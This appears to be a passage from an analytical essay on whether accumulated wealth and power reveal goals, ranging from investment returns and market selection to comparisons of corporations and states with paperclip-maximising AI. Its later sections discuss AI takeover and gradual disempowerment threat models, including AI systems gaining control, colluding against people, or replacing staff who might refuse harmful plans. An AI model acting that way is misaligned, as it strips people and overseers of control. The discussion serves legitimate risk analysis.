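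The average return on net worth was 3.8% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. Measured characteristics such as age, wealth and exposure to risk explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a constant advantage or disadvantage for each person raised this to about half. The other half includes luck.

These lasting personal differences had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which is enough to produce very unequal fortunes. Suppose two sisters each invest £100,000 and spend none of it for 30 years. One earns 3% a year and ends up with about £243,000, while the other earns 8% and ends up with about £1,006,000. Both saved the same amount, so the difference in their wealth doesn't show that the second sister cared more about money.

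Some people may earn more because they take more risk, but that can't be the whole explanation. Fagereng and colleagues found lasting differences even in the interest people received on bank deposits, which were fully insured. They suggest that financial knowledge, overcoming inertia and a talent for running businesses play a part. A person who cared intensely about money might work harder to acquire these advantages, but someone else might have learned them from a parent, and returns were correlated between parents and children.

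Wealth itself also seems to help. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns about 18 percentage points higher than those at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. This is partly because people near the bottom often have large debts, and the interest can make their returns negative. An heir with a good adviser can therefore get richer faster than a shopkeeper who is more focused on making money.

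Among people who started in the poorest tenth, 21% of business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7% of others. Perhaps people who badly want to be rich start businesses, but the owners who began in the poorest tenth could also include someone who had just borrowed heavily to open a clinic because she wanted to treat patients.

### Do surviving firms pursue profit?

Competition can also make a firm look purposeful. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear. In 1953, Milton Friedman used this idea to argue that economists can usually treat firms as if they maximise their expected returns, because firms that happen to behave that way will prosper while the others lose resources. Alchian was more cautious, because a firm can survive by doing better than its rivals, even if it doesn't maximise its returns.

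Suppose 100 bakers choose where to open by throwing darts at a map. Twenty bakers end up near the railway station and make a profit, and the other 80 close. A visitor will see that every remaining bakery is near the station and may assume that the bakers chose the sites for their customers.

If the station later moves across town, the survivors will stay where they are and lose money, whereas a baker who wanted profit would look for new premises. New dart-throwers may eventually fill the streets around the new station, so the trade as a whole adapts even though no baker does. Similarly, the thermostat failed a test of agency by itself but passed when considered together with its designers.

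Market selection doesn't necessarily favour firms that maximise profit. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that in their model such firms are certain to fail eventually, while some others may last for ever. They define profit as the expected value of all the money the owners take out, with later withdrawals counting for less. A firm fails when its capital runs out.

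Imagine a shop that gains £100,000 in 60% of years and loses £100,000 in the rest. Money left in the shop protects it against losses, but the owner can't spend it, and each extra £100,000 adds less protection than the last. If she discounts future payments at 5% a year, she gets the most value from them by keeping up to £300,000 in the shop and taking out anything above that. Three bad years in a row will then ruin the shop, even if it Starts with a full reserve. From that starting point, it lasts about 21 years on average and has less than a 1 in 200 chance of lasting a century.

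An owner who starts with the same reserve but never takes anything out has a 70% chance of keeping the shop open for ever, though she gets nothing from it. If she takes a steady £10,000 a year, half of the shop's average earnings, the chance falls to about 50%. Even if the shop never fails, those payments are worth only £200,000 today, while the profit-maximising owner can expect payments worth about £380,000.

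Suppose that ten profit-maximising shops and two cautious ones open every year, and that on average one of the two cautious shops never closes. The number of profit-maximising shops will settle at around 206, because each lasts about 20.6 years. The number of permanent shops will keep growing by about one a year, so after about two centuries most of the shops in business will be cautious.

The cautious owners still have to persuade somebody to invest. Dutta and Radner argue that an unusually productive firm can pay investors the going rate and have money left over, which its manager can keep in reserve. This wouldn't work if anyone could copy the most productive firms instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only the copies that maximised profit. Dutta and Radner's main model also excludes takeovers of firms that hoard too much. They accept that the threat of a takeover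 might limit hoarding, though it need not eliminate it.

The result also concerns the very long run, and most public companies are too short-lived to show whether they could last for ever. The most common type of firm also may not hold most of the wealth. In a related model that Dutta and Radner mention, cautious firms come to outnumber profit-maximisers, but the few profit-maximisers left hold most of the money.

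Other models of selection give different answers. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), selection does favour profit-maximising firms, but the market's long-run behaviour still differs from what standard theory predicts. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may outlast its rivals through spite, which means reducing its own profit in order to reduce theirs by more. For example, a ferry company might run so many extra boats that its own profit falls by £10,000 and its rival's by £40,000. If a bank will lend only to whichever company is doing better, the spiteful one will survive.

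The managers of an old company with a lot of cash may want power, may fear bankruptcy, or may never have reconsidered a policy that happened to work. An observer can't tell which from the company's survival alone.

### Hoarding cash that nobody can keep

People may even build up reserves that do them no good. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, gave participants a problem much like the shop owner's. Each controlled a cash account that rose or fell at random five times a second, rising slightly more often than it fell. The participant set a maximum balance, and the computer paid out anything above it. If the account reached zero, the participant was bankrupt until the next round.

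Each round ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account disappeared. Participants had clear instructions that only withdrawals counted towards earnings, and each played dozens of rounds. In both versions of the task, the most profitable maximum was 7 points.

In one version, the most profitable policy also gave the account a good chance of surviving, and participants learned to use something close to it. In the other, maximising profit meant accepting a high risk of bankruptcy, and participants kept setting the maximum too high, even when Oprea changed the feedback, the numbers and the task description.

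Caution about money can't explain this. In a supplement to the article, Oprea shows that a higher maximum made earnings more variable as well as lower on average, because cash in the account could vanish at any moment. Someone who hated risk enough would have taken everything out immediately, gone bankrupt and kept the money. Setting the maximum too low also reduced earnings less than setting it too high, but hardly anyone set it too low on average.

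Oprea concludes that the participants had a bias towards survival. They may have carried over a rule from ordinary life, where bankruptcy is usually a disaster. Some may have disliked watching a bankrupt account until the round ended. An observer who judged their goals by the size of the reserve would have thought they wanted a large balance, even though they couldn't keep any of it.

### From power back to goals

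Even if single-minded people have an advantage, most people at the top may not be single-minded. Suppose 10% of people care only about power, and 10% of them reach the top of their field, compared with 2% of everyone else. Single-minded people would then make up only about 36% of those at the top.

| Out of 1,000 people | Number | Reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| Single-minded | 100 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 18 |

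Single-minded people are five times as likely to reach the top, but they make up only 10 of the 28 people there, or 36%. Everyone else starts out nine times as numerous. In general,

odds at the top = odds in the population × relative chance of getting there.

Here the odds that someone at the top is single-minded are 1/9 × 5 = 5/9. If only 1% of people were single-minded, the same advantage would make them 5% of those at the top. If success were pure luck, the relative chance would be 1, and people at the top would be no more single-minded than anyone else.

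Nobody knows the real numbers, but the personality studies described earlier give little reason to think that the relative chance is very large. It could still build up over a career. If the same people had to win a second contest in which single-mindedness gave the same fivefold advantage, the odds would rise to 25/9, and 74% of the winners would be single-minded. A party leader has usually won more contests than a local councillor. But the advantage may shrink at later stages, when everyone left is ambitious and colleagues have had years to notice who can't be trusted.

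A lack of power is even weaker evidence that someone doesn't want it, since 90 of the 100 single-minded people in the example never reach the top.

A state's wealth and power are also hard to interpret because much of what it holds came from earlier generations. A government may rule a vast territory because a king conquered it 300 years ago, and may have kept it because no strong rival was nearby. The territory's size may reflect the king's aims, or geography, more than what the present cabinet wants. An heir's fortune may likewise reflect the aims of whoever built it more than the heir's own.

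### Watching what happens next

A fortune is better evidence about its owner's goals when we can see how she responds to a change. The table compares what we should expect from three kinds of owner.

| What happens | Luck or fixed habits | Wants enough for some purpose | Wants as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual source of income fails | Carries on as before | Finds another source if still short | Finds another source |
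| She can give up income now for more control later | No consistent response | Accepts if the control serves her purpose | Accepts if the eventual gain is large enough |
| She reaches a comfortable level | May continue or stop | Eases off | Continues |

Suppose a man has grown rich from a toll bridge, and the government builds a free one beside it. If he sells the land for housing or starts a ferry, he was probably pursuing something the tolls had helped him get. If he keeps collecting tolls from fewer and fewer drivers, habit is a better explanation, unless he is too ill to act or every alternative would lose money.

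Changing methods doesn't show what he wanted the money for. A choice between money and control shows more. Suppose an investor pays £11 for a share with a vote when an otherwise identical share without one costs £10. She is paying £1 for influence over the company, but she may still expect that influence to make her richer. Her choice would be stronger evidence that she wanted control if she had good advice that the votes would never earn back the extra £1.

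The best evidence that someone doesn't want unlimited wealth or power is that they stop accumulating it when they could easily continue. A woman who sells her business and turns down an easy chance to double her money seems to have had enough. If she stops because she is exhausted or a court has broken up her company, she might still want more. If she continues, her goal is harder to infer, because she may be saving for a purpose she hasn't mentioned or may just enjoy the work.

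These observations can greatly improve a guess about which of the 28 people at the top are single-minded. Suppose all of them lose their main source of power, and 80% of the single-minded ones look for another, compared with 30% of the rest. We should then expect 8 single-minded people and 5.4 others to look, so about 60% of those looking would be single-minded. Suppose 60% of these single-minded people would also accept a large loss now for control in ten years, compared with 20% of the others. About 82% of the people who do both would then be single-minded.

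The percentages are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by recording how people, firms or governments respond when they lose a source of money or power. The records would need to include those who never recover, to avoid survivorship bias.

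## Are companies and states already paperclip maximisers?

Some writers think we don't need such records to know what companies want. They think every company wants money and will ignore almost any harm it causes in getting it, so the world is already full of paperclip maximisers.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) compares companies to an AI in a story told by Elon Musk. The AI has to pick strawberries, and works out that it could pick the most by destroying civilisation and covering the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether this was a good idea, as most adults can. Then he realised that companies don't ask either. Their managers could, but markets don't reward them for it. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with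 bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang concludes that technology billionaires fear an AI that stops at nothing because they behave that way themselves. In a 2023 essay quoted in Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he calls capitalism a machine that will do anything to stop people turning it off. That description fits competition between companies better than it fits any single company. Owners will usually sell a company for a good enough price, but competition continues whichever company closes.

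Scott Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) accepts that companies resemble paperclip maximisers, but argues that this doesn't make superintelligent AI less dangerous. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent AI might be in a similar position. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but that doesn't show that fusion plants are impossible. Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, in which case he and Alexander could both be right.

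### Slow AI

In *Dude you broke the Future*, another science-fiction writer, Charles Stross (2017), calls companies "slow AIs". Each has an official goal, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, but they all share the hidden goal of maximising revenue. Stross says that money is as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one.

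Stross's comparison with breathing counts against him. Mammals have to breathe, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible. A company that has to cover its costs may likewise want only enough money to do so. Companies are also unlikely to maximise revenue, because a shop could take in billions by selling £10 notes for £9. Profit is a more plausible target, but large companies can leave millions of dollars of it unclaimed, as the supermarkets that charged the same price in every shop did. Stross concedes that companies have several aims, including profit, new markets and whatever their current boss wants.

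Stross makes a stronger case about whole industries. Carmakers depend on oil companies, road builders and insurers, and together they lobby for laws and towns that suit cars. Stross describes the deaths of about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. But cars have become much safer since the 1930s, largely because governments insisted on it. He thinks regulators often fail, either because they come from the industry they regulate or because they act too late. Europe's top court didn't rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company was founded.

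### Artificial people

In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to states. He argues that people began handing over control of their lives centuries ago, when they created modern states and corporations. These "artificial persons" can handle more information than any individual and pursue projects that outlast any human being (Publishers Weekly, *The Handover*). Runciman compares the state to a general AI, which serves many purposes, and the corporation to a narrow AI, which serves a few (Slashdot, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*).

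This claim is more modest than Chiang's. A state can make decisions that no individual would make, and have no conscience of its own, without maximising anything. A government that runs schools, courts and an army has too many aims to be a paperclip maximiser. Runciman also thinks that states and corporations differ from AIs in some ways. New Statesman (2023) quotes him on the "human dimension of the state". He sees its short-sightedness and divisions as an obstacle to using technology well. Those divisions also make it harder for a state to pursue one goal at everyone's expense.

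### An argument that seems to prove too much

The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies are like superintelligent AI and haven't destroyed us, perhaps AI won't either. Grace developed this argument in 2022 by setting out what she took to be the basic case that AI could cause a catastrophe, then replacing "AI system" with "corporation".

| Step | For AI | For companies |
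|---|---|---|
| It will have goals | Systems that pursue goals are useful to the people who build them | Companies that pursue goals are useful to their owners |
| Its goals will be bad | Nobody knows how to specify everything people value, and a goal such as "maximise revenue" may work well until the system is powerful | Nobody knows how to give a company everything people value as its goal either |
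| It will gain control | Systems more capable than people will take power, quickly or gradually | Large companies can do things no individual can, and they gain money and influence |

The first step fits companies fairly well, though Grace points out that a system can push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. The second is partly right, because profit is not the same as human welfare. But the two overlap, since companies earn most of their money by selling things people want. The third has not come true. Companies cause serious problems, but people and governments have mostly kept them under some kind of control.

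If companies satisfy the premises and the disaster hasn't happened, the argument about AI must be missing a premise. Grace suggests that companies may not have caused the disaster because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. Anyone who relies on one of these explanations has to add it to the original argument and show that it distinguishes AI from companies. Grace still considers an AI catastrophe a reasonable concern.

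### Would the staff refuse?

In the online article *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths. But he adds that even these companies consist of human beings, who might balk at turning everyone into paperclips.

Suppose a company's plan needs the help of 500 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and alerting the police. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the plan needs only 50 employees, the chance is about 61%, and if it needs five, the chance is about 95%.

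Real employees don't decide independently whether to take part in a plan. Many will go along because their colleagues do, and managers can divide up the work so that few people understand the whole plan. Tobacco companies, for example, hid for decades what they knew about cancer. So human staff are better protection against plans that would horrify almost anyone than against slow or distant harm. This protection would weaken if AI replaced the staff, unless the AI systems also refused to take part.

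### Can a company think faster than its staff?

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, companies come closest to the second kind, but only in a limited sense.

Yudkowsky points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts. Other tasks are hard to divide. He thinks that in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would have played go little better than its best player. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

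Asking more people for ideas and choosing the best one also brings diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 is only about 4.4 above it.

Extra staff can't speed up steps that have to follow one another. Suppose an aircraft takes 1,000 years of work to design, and five of those years consist of such steps. With n engineers, the design takes

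5 + 995/n years.

A thousand engineers need about six years to finish the design, and 100,000 still need slightly more than five. But if each of the thousand thought 50 times as fast, they would finish in about six weeks. So this difference between companies and AI would disappear if a company used fast AI systems to do the work. The company would still have to wait for wind-tunnel tests and factories, which wouldn't run any faster.

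### Pulling in different directions

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) points out that a company's employees share only some of its aims and find it hard to coordinate. An executive may turn down a profitable deal because she could go to prison for it, or because she doesn't want to work late. In the survey described earlier, raters judged cleverer organisations to be less coherent, which also suggests that organisations don't consistently maximise a single goal, although the survey's measure was crude.

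Yudkowsky adds that an outsider can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals. By contrast, he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to have already found any improvement a human could suggest.

Replacing employees with AI would remove some of this incoherence, because copies of one system wouldn't compete for promotion unless somebody gave them a reason to. But some of the conflict in a company comes from its owners and departments, who might give their AI systems conflicting instructions. Companies also may not want perfectly single-minded workers. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI might feel the same.

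### Rivals and the law

Jenner and Treutlein worry less about companies than about AI, mainly because no company has a clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, roughly one in 4,000 people alive. If it tried to seize power, it would face governments, competitors and its own customers. An AI developer could make millions more copies of a system if it had the computers to run them.

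They accept that economic competition could also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but expect this to happen much more slowly than AI improves. Rivals mainly limit a company's ability to get ahead of them. Rivals do less to prevent harm that all the companies cause together, as with the farmers who polluted their lake.

The law can still change what a company does. Chiang asked in 2017 why Facebook offered no paid version without adverts. Its owner, Meta, began selling one in Europe in 2023, after courts and regulators had limited how it could use people's data.

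A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply thought that such restraints might also apply to AI. A soldier with modern weapons is far more powerful than one with a sword, but cannot take over the world alone, because others have modern weapons too. Other AI systems could similarly keep a powerful one in check. Jenner and Treutlein answered that AI systems might work together against people, or that one might improve too fast for anyone to respond. The history of weapons also shows why the second possibility matters. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, who had steel weapons and horses that their opponents lacked.

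### A company with an army

The East India Company is a good test of how much restraints on companies matter, because for a long time it had few. Founded in London in 1600, it had a monopoly on English trade with Asia and soldiers to guard its trading posts. In 1757, one of its officers, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after plotting with the ruler's own commander. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It could then use the taxes to buy Indian goods and pay Indian soldiers, and so conquer more land. By 1803, its army had nearly 200,000 men, according to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019).

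When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company went on collecting the land tax. Its governor, Warren Hastings, estimated in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though modern estimates vary widely. He also reported that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because its officials had kept the revenue up by force. The Company is a strong example of what Chiang describes, a company that ignores the harm it causes.

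Yet the Company was a poor maximiser. By 1772 it couldn't pay its debts and had to ask the British government for a loan. Its officials often put their own fortunes first, and Clive personally received £234,000 after Plassey. The directors in London frequently opposed new wars because of the cost, but a letter could take six months to reach India. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered huge territories before London recalled him in 1805. The size of the Company's empire is therefore weak evidence that its directors wanted as much land as possible.

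The British state, rather than a commercial rival, ended the East India Company's rule. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 in return for more control, put its political decisions under a government board in 1784, and ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. After many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the British government took over its territories. Parliament was slow to act partly because many of its members owned shares in the Company, and Indians remained under foreign rule after the takeover.

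The Company's history supports Grace's idea that the argument about AI lacks a premise, since the Company's power depended on conditions most companies don't have. The history is less reassuring about what happens without restraints, because two of the things that brought the Company down, a stronger government and soldiers who could rebel, might not exist for a company with an army of machines.

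### Are governments a better comparison?

One critic of Grace objected that she should have chosen governments rather than companies, because governments are the most powerful human groups and the most dangerous AI systems will probably be the most powerful ones. Governments have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity, and have come close to using them several times. Companies might have built such weapons too if governments had let them. This is plausible because the East India Company bought the best weapons of its day.

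States have also caused disasters by pursuing a single number. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government based its grain demands on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Communist Party leaders eventually reduced the demands and began importing food, but only after most of the deaths. A paperclip maximiser would have changed course in response to the deaths only if they meant fewer paperclips.

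The critic wasn't sure whether the record of governments helps or hurts the case that AI is dangerous. I think it weakens Grace's argument, because it is harder to say that powerful artificial agents have stayed under control when we count states that have killed millions of their own citizens. But no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever, partly because every government has needed people to carry out its orders. Other states have also restrained governments, and would still do so if machines carried out those orders, at least while no state got far ahead of the others.

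### If machines replaced the staff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that much of our control over companies and states comes from their need for us. People can vote, buy from someone else or go to court, but companies and states also depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep enough people working and obeying. If AI could meet these needs more cheaply, companies and states might gradually stop serving people, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

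Suppose workers pay £80 of every £100 a government collects in tax. If a tenth of them stop earning in protest, the government loses £8. If automated companies later provide most of its revenue and workers pay only £10 of every £100, the same protest costs it £1. The workers may still have the vote, but they have less to threaten the government with if it ignores the election result.

Kulveit and his colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another. For example, rich automated companies could pay for lobbying and for media that make people more willing to accept the change. Competition would put companies and countries at a disadvantage if keeping people in charge slowed them down. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) had already described an extreme scenario in which companies automate their workers and managers, and economic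 activity serves only to produce more economic activity. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho presents a related danger as an unlikely but serious possibility, that human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment is likely if developers can make each AI system do what they intend without much extra cost. People would then still own companies and could use AI to look after their interests. For instance, a shareholder could ask an honest AI adviser whether she was losing control of her company and what to do about it.

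This is a good objection to the idea that everybody would lose power. It is less reassuring for people who own few shares, because a company could obey its owners perfectly and no longer need anyone else. Good advice also might not be enough to escape a competitive trap, since the fish farmers already understood the one they were in.

Countries that live off oil offer a rough test of whether people can keep power over a state that depends less on their taxes. Many of these countries are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, and it has put much of the oil money into a public fund. That suggests people can keep power if they already have strong institutions. But Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, police the streets and run the oil industry.
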